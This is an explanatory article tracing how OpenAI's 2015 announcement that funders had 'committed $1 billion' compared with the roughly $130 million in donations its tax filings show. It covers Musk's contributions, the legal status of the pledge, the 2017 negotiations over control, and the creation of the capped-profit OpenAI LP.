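# OpenAI's $1 billion founding pledge and the roughly $130 million it received

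## How the $1 billion figure was set in 2015

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence organisation that develops ChatGPT. Its founders set it up as a research charity in December 2015 and announced that its funders had "committed $1 billion". Its tax filings show about $130 million in contributions by the end of 2019. OpenAI later cited the shortage of donations as one reason for taking on investors. In 2026, lawyers argued over the $1 billion pledge before a jury in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of the founders, had brought against OpenAI.

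OpenAI, Inc. was incorporated as a Delaware nonprofit on 8 December 2015, three days before the public announcement. Its co-chairs were Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who worked at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever, a machine learning researcher, became research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. In its launch post, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to develop digital intelligence for the good of all people, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The lab had no investors, so it would depend on donors to pay for its researchers and computers.

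### The announcement

Brockman and Sutskever, who signed the post, named nine funders. Six were individuals: Altman, Brockman, Musk, Reid Hoffman (a co-founder of LinkedIn), Jessica Livingston (a co-founder of Y Combinator) and Peter Thiel (a co-founder of PayPal). The other three were Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud-computing business), the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research, a nonprofit offshoot of Y Combinator. "In total, these funders have committed $1 billion", they wrote, adding in the same sentence that OpenAI expected to "only spend a tiny fraction of this in the next few years". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reposted the text the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. The funding sentence on OpenAI's site still matches the one in that copy.

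The $1 billion was a total for the whole group. Brockman and Sutskever did not say how much each funder had pledged, when the money would be paid, or how much would come as services instead of cash, although one of the nine funders sells computing time. The remark about a "tiny fraction" is equally important because it meant that no funder had to hand over much money soon. A reader in 2015 could not have known whether the lab had $1 billion behind it or only a few years' budget and some very rich supporters.

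### From $100 million to $1 billion

In late 2015, Altman and Brockman initially planned to raise $100 million, according to a post by OpenAI (2024) about its history with Musk.

*All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's running list of exhibits for The Verge, describes an October 2015 email exchange that became an exhibit at the 2026 trial. According to Field's summary, Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk and asked whether Musk could donate an additional $30 million over five years. These amounts don't fit easily with OpenAI's later account. If Musk was to commit $100 million and then add $30 million, the plan already exceeded $100 million without any other donors. Perhaps $100 million was the size of the whole fund and $30 million was the part Altman wanted from Musk, but that is a guess, and Field's summary suggests otherwise.

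In the same October exchange, Altman told Musk that Bill Gates had not yet committed, though he hoped to have Gates "locked down next week", and that Mark Zuckerberg would probably stay out because Facebook had its own AI lab. Neither man appears among the nine funders in December. Musk, the largest prospective donor, did not address the sums in his reply. He called governance critical because he did not want to pay for something that later went in the wrong direction.

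Musk's involvement grew over the following weeks. He objected to a plan that would have made the lab look like a subsidiary of Y Combinator, and the others agreed to make it independent. By 21 November, according to text messages shown at the trial, Sutskever was writing to Brockman on the assumption that Musk would bankroll the project.

The next day, 22 November, Brockman sent Musk an early draft of the launch post and the offer letter he was sending to recruits, with a salary of $175,000. Musk proposed the $1 billion figure in his reply that evening, and Fortune (2024) printed the passage on money in full. He wanted "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google or Facebook were spending. "I think we should say that we are starting with a $1B funding ..." he wrote. "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

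Musk wanted a number that would make the lab look credible. He compared the proposed figure with rivals' budgets and found it too small to announce, rather than costing a research programme or adding up what donors had offered. He worried most about the impression it would make on the small pool of researchers whom Google and Facebook were also courting. On 8 December, in another exchange that Field lists, Musk told Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". On launch day Altman passed on a rumour that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was about to make the new recruits massive counteroffers. People choosing between a rich company and an untested charity would want to know that the charity could still pay them in three years, and a pledge of $1 billion was more reassuring than one of $100 million.

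Musk's email went beyond advice on publicity. In its last two sentences, he asserted that the money existed and offered to cover any shortfall. His offer meant that the people drafting the post could announce the total without first adding up what the other eight funders had promised.

When OpenAI quoted this email in the body of its 2024 post, it replaced the comparison with Google and Facebook and the sentence "This is real" with ellipses. Those three words are the best evidence in the email that Musk was vouching for the billion as a real sum of money. Without them, the passage reads a little more like a suggestion about messaging ("we should say") followed by an offer of help. OpenAI had no obvious motive for cutting them, since they support its complaint that Musk promised money and did not deliver it. It also included the emails, with redactions, at the end of the post, as PC Gamer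 noted when it quoted the passage with the sentence restored. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI trimmed the quotation for length.

### How the commitment changed in the retelling

Reporters began to alter the wording within hours. Some coverage that Friday kept to the original and said that the backers had "pledged" the money. But in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, Higginbotham (2015) wrote for Fortune that several technology giants had "banded together to invest $1 billion", although a charity has no shares to sell and its donors get no return. Two days later, SiliconANGLE published *Elon Musk and others spend $1B on establishing not-for-profit artificial intelligence firm* (2015). The headline described the money as already spent, and the article said the company was launching "with $1 billion in donations" from Musk, Altman, Thiel, Livingston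 and Hoffman. It left out four of the nine funders, including all three organisations, and the warning that OpenAI would spend only a tiny fraction of the money for years.

A later change has had greater consequences because it attributed the whole $1 billion pledge to Musk. OpenAI's 2024 post said only that he "said we should announce an initial $1B funding commitment". Thirteen months later, in counterclaims against Musk in federal court, OpenAI (2025) alleged that he had "pledged $1 billion in donations to the organization" and "never honored" the pledge. Its lawyers based this on the November email, which they quoted without its opening comparison or "This is real". They added their own interpretation, that Musk had assured the others the commitment "would come from him".

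This reading has some merit, because someone who guarantees a total can end up owing most of it. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had received more than $90 million from donors other than Musk, so if his offer covered the full $1 billion, with no time limit, he would have had to provide roughly $900 million. But guaranteeing the remainder is different from pledging the whole amount, and the announcement named eight others alongside Musk. The counterclaims omit those eight from their account of the $1 billion.

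News coverage of the trial then repeated the error in describing OpenAI's 2015 launch. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported that at its launch the nonprofit "said Musk committed to eventually donating as much as $1 billion". OpenAI did not say this at its launch.

William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, cross-examined Musk on 29 April 2026. One of Musk's answers became the title of a live report from the courtroom, *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026). Savitt then asked whether he had contributed anything near that sum. Musk talked about his reputation, his ideas and the name OpenAI, which he said he had come up with, until the judge told him to answer the question. He said he had contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms", and that he stopped because he had lost confidence in the organisation's leaders.

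This testimony is good evidence that Musk had named a personal figure of $1 billion. The words "up to" set a ceiling, as someone would when offering to fill a gap of unknown size, and they fit the November email better than they fit OpenAI's pleading.

### Intention, promise, pledge and gift

Whether anyone owed OpenAI the missing money depends on what "committed" meant, and it may have meant several things. A statement of intent binds nobody. Under a conditional promise, the donor owes nothing until some event occurs, such as other donors falling short. An enforceable pledge is one that a court would order the donor to pay. Once the donor has paid, the gift belongs to the charity, and the donor has few ways to challenge it. One is to claim fraud, which a legal commentator named Brunson told Fortune (2026) requires the donor to prove that someone lied to him when he gave.

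Charitable pledges can be hard to enforce under American contract law because a promise ordinarily binds only if the other side gives something in exchange, and a donor usually asks for nothing. Courts have still enforced some pledges, mostly by looking at what the charity did after hearing the promise. California courts have traditionally treated a pledge as an offer that the donor can withdraw until the charity acts on it, for instance by starting a building or taking on debts. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, would make a charitable pledge binding without proof that the charity had relied on it. Only a minority of states have adopted this rule.

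Under the California approach, OpenAI would have had an argument for enforcing Musk's offer. It hired researchers in the weeks around the announcement, and the day after the launch it raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each, telling them that it was financially committed to them. But the difficulties look larger. Musk's offer set no date, its amount depended on what other people gave, and he made it to Brockman and Altman sixteen days before the charity existed. OpenAI had also said publicly that it would spend only a tiny fraction of the billion, so it could hardly claim to have taken on a billion dollars of obligations because of the offer. It does not seem to have tried to enforce it. In the opening statement of its counterclaims, OpenAI seeks an injunction and damages over what it calls Musk's campaign against the company, and cites the unpaid billion as part of the history.

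OpenAI's accounts provide a second test of whether the funders had promised the $1 billion. Under the 1993 contributions standard from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, a charity records a documented, unconditional promise as revenue when the donor makes it, even if the cash will arrive over many years, and discounts the later payments to their present value. It records a conditional promise only once the condition has been substantially met, and it does not record a stated intention at all. If the nine funders had made documented, unconditional promises of $1 billion in December 2015, OpenAI's accounts for that year should have shown at least several hundred million dollars in revenue. Its filings through 2019 show only about $130 million. This comparison is valid only if OpenAI used this method of accounting, since a charity that counts only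 cash would record nothing until the money came in. But like the emails, the filings suggest that most of the billion was an intention, backed by a conditional promise from Musk.

No signed pledge from Musk or any of the other eight seems to have come to light. Both sides have made statements that count against one, though each was arguing about something else. GigaLaw's *OpenAI Responds to Musk's Lawsuit, Denies Founding Agreement* quotes an early court filing in which OpenAI insisted that there was no founding agreement, "or any agreement at all with Musk". OpenAI was trying to defeat Musk's claim that a contract bound it to its original mission, but such a broad denial is hard to reconcile with its later claim that he failed to honour a pledge. Musk acknowledged on the stand that no contract governed the terms of his donation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating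 His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He was speaking of conditions on the money he had given, so his testimony leaves open what more he thought he owed.

How the founders treated the commitment in private may be a better guide than either statement. On 25 February 2016, eleven weeks after the announcement, Altman emailed Musk about OpenAI's financial needs. In the line from that email included in Tech Emails' index of trial documents, Altman asks whether Musk could give $20 million a year for the next three years. The request totals $60 million, or six per cent of the billion.

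## How much the nonprofit received, and from whom

OpenAI received $130.5 million in contributions from its founding to the end of 2019, about 13 per cent of the $1 billion it had announced. The figure comes from the Form 990s filed by OpenAI, Inc., the charity later known as OpenAI Nonprofit to distinguish it from the company it controls. Tax-exempt organisations in the United States file these returns each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Most of each return is public, and ProPublica's *Openai Inc* lists the main figures for 2016 to 2024.

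| Year | Contributions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13,784,637 | $13,784,637 |
| 2017 | $33,228,555 | $47,013,192 |
| 2018 | $49,917,797 | $96,930,989 |
| 2019 | $33,580,000 | $130,510,989 |
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $133,172,450 |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $133,175,516 |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $133,177,127 |
| 2023 | $5,023,159 | $138,200,286 |
| 2024 | $4,433 | $138,204,719 |

Published totals differ mostly because they stop at different years. The total is $130.5 million through 2019, $133.2 million through 2021, and $138.2 million through 2024. The 2019 figure is the most useful for judging the 2015 pledge, because OpenAI opened a for-profit arm in March 2019 and donations nearly stopped afterwards.

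The tax returns give yearly totals but don't break them down by donor. In its March 2024 post about Musk, OpenAI said he had given less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. Those figures add up to about $135 million, close to the total in the returns.

### Whether the $1 billion was ever on the books

A charity that follows the accounting rule for unconditional promises would have recorded such promises in 2015 and listed the unpaid part as an asset. Siviq, a website that republishes data from nonprofits' tax returns, shows that OpenAI had total assets of $0 at the start of 2016. OpenAI's net assets at the end of the year were $2,569,398, exactly equal to the year's surplus. It also entered zero for pledges receivable, meaning money donors have promised but not yet paid.

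These zeros do not rule out an unpaid $1 billion in OpenAI's financial statements. OpenAI ticked the box for accrual accounting, so it was not counting only cash, but it left unpaid pledges off its tax returns. In *Schedule O*, a page of notes attached to the 2018 return, OpenAI explained that a donor had pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid in 2018. The gift appears under 2017 in the financial statements and under 2018 on the tax return. The return showed total assets of only $10.5 million at the end of 2017, about half the size of that one pledge.

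The 2018 return removes most of this doubt because it reconciles the two sets of figures. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* lists revenue of $49,968,631 on the return and $29,968,631 in the audited accounts, and the $20 million pledge accounts for the whole difference. If OpenAI had recorded the $1 billion in its accounts in 2015, any payment towards it in 2018 would have produced a similar difference, since the return would count the money as new revenue and the accounts would not. The remaining $29.9 million that donors gave in 2018 was new revenue in both, so OpenAI had not been treating it as money owed since 2015. This check would miss a recorded pledge on which nobody paid anything that year, but nothing in the returns points to one, so OpenAI almost certainly never recorded the $1 billion in its accounts.

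### Musk's shrinking figure

The amount Musk said he had given fell by more than half in about three years. In March 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had donated $100 million, and a week later that he had given "the first $100 million", according to The Tribune's *Musk never donated $100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI*. In May he told CNBC that he wasn't sure of the exact number but it was "on the order of $50 million". In 2024 OpenAI said he had given less than $45 million. The two sides agreed on the amount by the trial in April 2026, when Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) reported OpenAI's figure as $38 million and Musk gave the same sum under oath the next day.

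The table rules out the larger claims about Musk's giving, even without evidence about individual donors. OpenAI's donors had given a total of $96.9 million by the end of 2018, ten months after Musk left the board, so he cannot have provided the first $100 million. Even $50 million is more than the nonprofit received from all donors in 2016 and 2017, the two years when he was most involved.

The $38 million appears to have come from many payments. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, testified about a summary of around 60 donations, Lopatto and Robertson (2026) reported for The Verge. Bloomberg reported that Musk had been making quarterly gifts and also paid the rent on an office building for OpenAI. Quarterly gifts over two years would be only eight payments, so most of the 60 were probably rent and other smaller items.

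In 2017, Musk offered four Tesla cars to Sutskever and others at OpenAI. He told the jury that he had paid full price for them, and Chris Clark, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had sent him a document confirming their value as a donation. The cars were a gift to OpenAI, not to the individual researchers, as both sides had agreed before the trial, but Lopatto and Robertson noted that Musk testified otherwise.

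OpenAI's figure for Musk's contributions fell from "less than $45 million" to $38 million. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI chose a safe upper limit in 2024, before anyone had gone through the payments for a trial. It may also have credited Musk with money that came through an intermediary and that the lawyers later assigned to someone else. The cars and the rent don't clearly explain the difference, because four cars would account for well under $1 million and the rent was probably in the summary already.

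Musk's quarterly gifts stopped during the founders' dispute over control of a planned for-profit company. Lopatto (2026) described an email exchange as part of the evidence on the pause in donations. In it, Birchall wrote that something "was ready to go out" when he heard that Musk had informed Brockman and Sutskever. Musk kept paying rent after the gifts ended. His $38 million was a little under two-thirds of the $60 million that Altman had asked about in February 2016.

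### Why reporters could trace only $15 million

In May 2023, the technology news site TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million to Musk in filings with the IRS and a state regulator, The Tribune reported. Another $23 million from Musk had reached OpenAI through routes that hide the original giver, so his claims looked even more inflated than they were.

OpenAI did not yet have tax-exempt status when it began raising money, so it asked Musk to give through YC.org, a charity linked to Altman that had been operating as YC Research. YC.org acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts donations for a project and passes them on. The Musk Foundation gave YC.org $10 million in 2016, and YC.org gave OpenAI $10 million. Private foundations have to publish their grants, so reporters could trace this gift from the Musk Foundation to OpenAI.

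The source of the 2017 money is less clear. YC.org gave OpenAI another $16 million that year, according to The Tribune, and TechCrunch concluded that at least $5 million of it was probably Musk's. The $15 million figure adds this $5 million to the $10 million, so a third of it is inferred.

Once OpenAI had its tax-exempt status, Musk switched to giving through donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity, according to a January 2026 court order published by FindLaw. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor puts money in, usually takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which charities should receive grants. The sponsor owns the money once it is donated and makes the grants in its own name, so its public tax return would list OpenAI among thousands of recipients without linking the grant to Musk.

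OpenAI's public tax returns don't identify its large donors either. Charities must list these donors for the IRS on Schedule B, but the public copy of OpenAI's has "restricted" in place of the names and amounts. For gifts made through a donor-advised fund, even the full version would normally list the fund's sponsor as the donor. TechCrunch's figure of $15 million was therefore a minimum, and the $38 million figure emerged only through a lawsuit. The court noted in its order that neither side had found a case in which YC.org or a donor-advised fund failed to pass on Musk's money when he directed it to OpenAI.

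### The other donors

Altman is the only individual whose gift can be worked out from the returns. In 2016 he lent OpenAI $3,750,000 for its operations. That year OpenAI reported a single noncash gift, worth $3,784,637, and gave "Loan Balance" as the valuation method. The $34,637 difference equals the interest expense OpenAI recorded for the year. Altman evidently forgave the loan and the interest, and OpenAI counted the forgiven debt as a contribution.

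Subtracting Altman's gift from the 2016 total leaves exactly $10 million, the amount of the YC.org grant. Another part of the return supports the match. To keep its status as a public charity, OpenAI had to show that its support did not come mainly from a few rich people. Grants from other public charities count in full towards this test, but gifts from any one person, company or private foundation count only up to 2 per cent of total support. OpenAI excluded $3,508,943 under this limit in 2016, exactly Altman's gift minus the 2 per cent, so nobody else gave enough directly to exceed it. All the cash OpenAI raised in its first full year seems to have been Musk's.

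More donors arrived in 2017, including Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. That March it announced a $30 million grant, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement, and ProPublica lists him as a director in every return from 2017 to 2021. Open Philanthropy was not one of the nine funders in the 2015 announcement, but if it paid in full, it gave nearly four-fifths as much as Musk.

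The $20 million that an unnamed donor pledged in 2017 might have been the rest of this grant, since Open Philanthropy would still have owed that amount after a first payment of $10 million. The dates fit less well, because OpenAI received the whole $20 million in 2018, while the published schedule would have spread it over 2018 and 2019.

According to OpenAI's 2024 post, Reid Hoffman paid for salaries and operations when Musk withheld money in late 2017. The post gives no amount. OpenAI was short of cash around then. It ended 2017 owing $3.0 million on loans from its officers or directors, which it had cleared by the end of 2018. Hoffman joined the board in 2019.

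OpenAI announced more donors and Musk's departure from the board in the same February 2018 post. The donors were Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur; Gabe Newell, the head of the video game company Valve; Michael Seibel of Y Combinator; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and the athletes Ashton Eaton and Brianne Theisen-Eaton. OpenAI also said Hoffman was increasing his contribution, but again gave no amounts. That year became the nonprofit's biggest for donations. Gifts included one of listed shares worth $5.0 million and one of intellectual property that OpenAI valued at $600,000, both from donors it did not name.

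The public charity test gives a rough check on how much came from large donors other than Musk. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 applies the test to five years of gifts, with a 2 per cent limit of about $2.7 million per donor. Direct donors exceeded that limit by a total of $41.0 million, which OpenAI excluded. Altman accounted for only $1.1 million of the excess, so at least one other donor must also have been over the limit. Adding back $2.7 million for each of the two gives a minimum of $46.4 million from large direct donors. Musk's cash came through YC.org and donor-advised funds, and the 2016 return shows that OpenAI did not apply the limit to his YC.org money. Most of the $46.4 million therefore probably came from donors other than Musk, which makes OpenAI's claim that such donors gave more than $90 million easier to believe.

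Three of the nine funders named in 2015 have gifts on the public record: Musk, Altman and Hoffman. YC Research also passed on $26 million as YC.org, but more than half of this was probably Musk's, and it's unclear how much, if any, was its own. OpenAI's tax returns show no identifiable gift from the other five (Brockman, Livingston, Thiel, Amazon Web Services and Infosys). This is weak evidence that they gave nothing, because the returns would omit their names even if they had given. If Open Philanthropy paid its full $30 million, about $61 million of the contributions up to 2021 came from donors other than Musk, Altman and Open Philanthropy. There is no public breakdown of that amount by donor.

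### Musk's share of the total

Musk's $38 million is 29 per cent of the $133.2 million that OpenAI received up to 2021. The true share may be slightly lower, because his total may include some rent that OpenAI's total leaves out. Charities don't count the free use of a building as a contribution on their Form 990s.

Musk's share of the early money was much larger. In 2022, he claimed to have provided "almost all the seed" funding, meaning the first money a start-up raises. His $38 million would have made up 81 per cent of contributions in 2016 and 2017 if it had all arrived in those years, but some of it was rent he paid later. If Open Philanthropy made its first $10 million payment on schedule, that payment and Altman's forgiven loan would leave Musk with at most 71 per cent of the two-year total.

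The claim is fair if "seed" means 2016 alone, when Musk apparently supplied all of the cash and 73 per cent of contributions overall. It is exaggerated if 2017 is included. More than 60 per cent of the donations OpenAI raised up to 2021 came after Musk had stopped his quarterly gifts.

### Discounted computing

Discounted or free computing is the largest kind of help the table could be missing. In September 2016, Altman sent Musk terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing for $10 million, according to emails disclosed in the lawsuit. The $50 million discount would have been worth more than all the contributions OpenAI received through 2017.

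A discount like this would not normally appear as a contribution on a Form 990, because it only lowers the charity's bill. Charities also exclude donated services and the free use of buildings from the contributions figure. The in-kind gifts that OpenAI itemised for 2016 and 2018 include no computing. Amazon Web Services could therefore have honoured its part of the 2015 commitment with free computing time without it appearing in the table.

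Counting this help would raise the total but still leave it far below the $1 billion announced. If OpenAI had received the whole Microsoft discount by the end of 2019, the total would have been about $180 million, or 18 per cent of the pledge.

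## How the funding gap led to the capped-profit company

Microsoft had offered OpenAI discounted computing in 2016, but by mid-2017 the lab's researchers wanted far more computing than donors were paying for. On 12 June, Sutskever told Musk that the smallest computer cluster a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. Researchers had learned to run a single experiment on hundreds of chips, so a lab with more chips could attempt experiments that smaller labs could not.

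A month later, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a plan for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could outperform people at most economically valuable work. He wanted OpenAI to go from 600 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He expected them to cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. Together, these costs came to about half of what donors gave OpenAI in 2017.

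The later stages were much more expensive. Sutskever wrote that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially each year, and that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, already had around 100,000 GPUs. He told Musk that funding was the biggest part of the plan outside the founders' control.

### The 2017 negotiations

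The founders began discussing a for-profit company that July. Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be right any more. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Musk was still making his quarterly gifts, so their end can't have prompted the talks.

Brockman and Sutskever initially wanted to raise much more than $100 million, because they thought a data centre alone would cost that much. Zilis suggested to Musk that a first round of $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them. In the emails from that summer made public through the lawsuit, nobody seems to have suggested collecting the $1 billion that OpenAI had announced in 2015.

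The founders could not agree on control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, and Brockman understood him to be fairly firm on 50 to 60 per cent. Altman testified that Musk had at one point suggested 90 per cent (Luciano-Adams, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, 2026). On 13 September, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He would appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have one seat each. Musk told the court in 2026 that as more investors joined, the board would grow to 12 or more and his majority stake would shrink, Bloomberg reported. Altman testified that Musk refused to sign a contract making his control temporary (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

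On 20 September, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, warning that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk answered nine minutes later, in an exchange reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He told them to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would "no longer fund OpenAI" until they firmly committed to staying. Within the hour he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept his earlier terms, which he was no longer offering.

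The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman described the same events to the jury as Musk cutting off donations of $5 million a quarter after not getting his way. The timing supports Altman's account, but in his email Musk asked the researchers to stay at the nonprofit and did not ask for control of a company. Musk's conditions soon became more demanding. In October, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that committing meant giving Musk two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time, and agreeing not to recruit colleagues away. Brockman and Sutskever never accepted these terms.

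### Dependence on one donor

Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter, or $20 million a year, equal to 70 per cent of what the nonprofit spent in 2017. Even with the money Hoffman put in to fill the gap, OpenAI finished the year with net assets of $7.1 million, enough for three months at that year's rate of spending.

Musk's share was so large partly because the other funders had given so little, and he resented it. In notes from November 2017 that OpenAI published, Brockman recorded Musk saying that he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions". Musk also complained that people named on OpenAI's website had not contributed. By then the lab would have struggled without him.

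This weakened the nonprofit in the talks. Because the pledges weren't enforceable, it depended on Musk's goodwill for each quarterly payment and could lose his money if it turned down his terms. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in their September email that they had kept quiet about their concerns because they feared losing him, and that they had been willing to give up equity and make themselves "easily firable" to work with him.

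Musk's leverage was limited because he needed the researchers too. The lab was worth little without them, which explains why he asked for a promise to stay. Brockman's November notes describe the founders as in a "great position of power" that could disappear quickly. They refused Musk despite the cost, but his rent payments continued until 2020.

### The alternatives

The founders first tried to raise more donations. In September 2017, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, disliked the for-profit plan and may have offered more support if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment.

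Brockman wrote in his November notes that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018. Musk told him that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw that the long-term plan required $10 billion. The nonprofit received $49.9 million in contributions in 2018, a third of Brockman's upper limit, and $20 million of that was a pledge from the year before. Altman, whose more cautious forecast had been right, later testified that he and Brockman had raised about $50 million from donors, which was far too little.

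At the end of January 2018, Brockman told Musk that the people he had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. They would provide much more money if they could expect some of it back.

The founders also considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, to raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary. Zilis later described it as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", which apparently meant that buyers would pay early for computing time. In mid-January 2018, according to OpenAI, Musk supported the sale and said it solved the long-term funding problem. Members of OpenAI's safety team worried about its unintended effects. By 31 January Musk had turned against the sale, warning that it would make OpenAI and everyone associated with it lose their credibility. Brockman replied that the founders had been moving towards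 the same view.

Musk preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla in 2017, made the financial case in an email that Musk forwarded to the others. Karpathy estimated that DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016, excluding computing, were about $250 million, roughly 22 times OpenAI's total spending that year. He argued that profits from self-driving cars could eventually pay for AI research on Google's scale. But Brockman and Sutskever had already decided they would rather keep OpenAI a nonprofit than join Tesla, and Musk left the board that February.

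By March 2018, Altman was working on an investment that would cap returns at 50 times the amount invested, and four or five large companies were interested. In April he hoped to complete a first round within four to six weeks, mostly with Hoffman's money. OpenAI did not announce the new company until almost eleven months later, and by then the cap for first-round investors had doubled to 100 times.

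### How much money was left

The nonprofit's spending rose quickly while the founders looked for money. It spent $11.2 million in 2016, $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018, according to figures on ProPublica. The total of $91.5 million was about 94 per cent of the contributions it had received by then. At the end of 2018 it had assets of $25.9 million and liabilities of $23.8 million. The remaining $2.2 million would have covered about two weeks of spending at the 2018 rate.

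Yet on 17 December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI "should have enough for the next ~2 years even with aggressive growth". The nonprofit's own money could not have lasted that long. Even without subtracting its debts, its assets would have covered only six months of spending at the 2018 rate, and the $33.6 million that donors gave in 2019 would have added less than eight months.

Altman was probably counting money from investors, since donations alone don't add up to the two years. After Musk resigned, the remaining directors had approved creating a for-profit subsidiary and offering shares in it, according to The Mendocino Voice's report on Altman's testimony. In the December email, Altman said he would rather discuss fundraising in person than in writing. On 6 March 2019 he told Musk that the new company had raised its first round, led by Hoffman and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla.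 He did not give the size of the round or say when the investors had committed, so this explanation is an inference.

### OpenAI LP

OpenAI announced the company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. It was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners put in money or work without managing it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. OpenAI (2019) called the partnership a "capped-profit" company.

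The cap limited first-round investors to 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could get back up to $1 billion, and any returns above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated caps with each partner and expected them to be lower in later rounds. A cap of 100 times would matter only if the company became one of the most valuable in the world. The founders were planning for that possibility, since they expected AGI to create far more value than they would owe investors.

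The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, came before their financial interests. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at a time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, such as whether to pay out profits.

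The draft announcement that Altman had emailed to Musk five days earlier was more direct about fundraising. It said that OpenAI expected to need many billions of dollars and continued, "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit". In the published version, the founders replaced this with a statement that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. Neither version mentioned the 2015 commitment, so the public still had no reason to think that most of the money had never arrived.

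Most of the staff moved to the company, which had about 100 employees and took over the research programme. The nonprofit kept its educational programmes and policy work. Its expenses fell to $3.3 million in 2019, although this probably understates the work it paid for early in the year. Its tax return lists ordinary wages as negative $1.3 million, which suggests that the company reimbursed the nonprofit for some staff costs.

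The two sides in the lawsuit disagree about what the nonprofit gave up. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, said that it had transferred all its assets to the company and had no employees from 2018 to 2024, Luciano-Adams reported. The tax returns contradict both claims. The nonprofit's net assets rose from $2.2 million to $30.8 million during 2019, and it was still paying several technical staff in 2020 and at least one in 2022. TechCrunch's *The nonprofits accelerating Sam Altman's AI vision* (2023) likewise found that the nonprofit had kept its financial assets and had not used them to set up the commercial business. Toberoff's argument is stronger for the research programme and most of the people who could continue it, which went to the company and were worth far more than the cash.

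The nonprofit had its largest surplus in 2019, the year it handed over most of its work to the capped-profit company. It spent about a tenth of what donors gave it that year. Some of its money later paid for trials of universal basic income, a regular payment to people regardless of their work or wealth.

### Microsoft's $1 billion

Altman had told Musk in March that OpenAI was discussing an investment of several billion dollars. In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion, the same amount that nine funders had supposedly committed together in 2015. In return, it got a stake that Brockman called "significant but not majority" and the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, though it had not yet used that right. Microsoft was not part of the first round, and OpenAI would not disclose the cap on Microsoft's returns.

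Some of the money was likely to go back to Microsoft, because its cloud service became the preferred platform for OpenAI's research. Microsoft also became the preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. OpenAI again relied heavily on one backer, but this one had agreed to terms and expected a financial return.

Kahn (2019) wrote in the Fortune article *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands...* that the nonprofit had been "endowed with $1 billion" but still needed more money. In fact, donors had given less than $100 million by the end of 2018. The mistake was easy to make after the 2015 announcement, and it made the change to a capped-profit company look like proof that $1 billion had not been enough.

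### Would the full $1 billion have been enough?

Altman told the jury that Musk had "not come through on his promises" and that OpenAI had been "left for dead". By his account, the missing donations forced the nonprofit to find investors. However, in a 2024 post about Musk, OpenAI's founders wrote that they had realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, more than they thought any nonprofit could raise. In that case, they would have needed investors even if every funder had paid in full.

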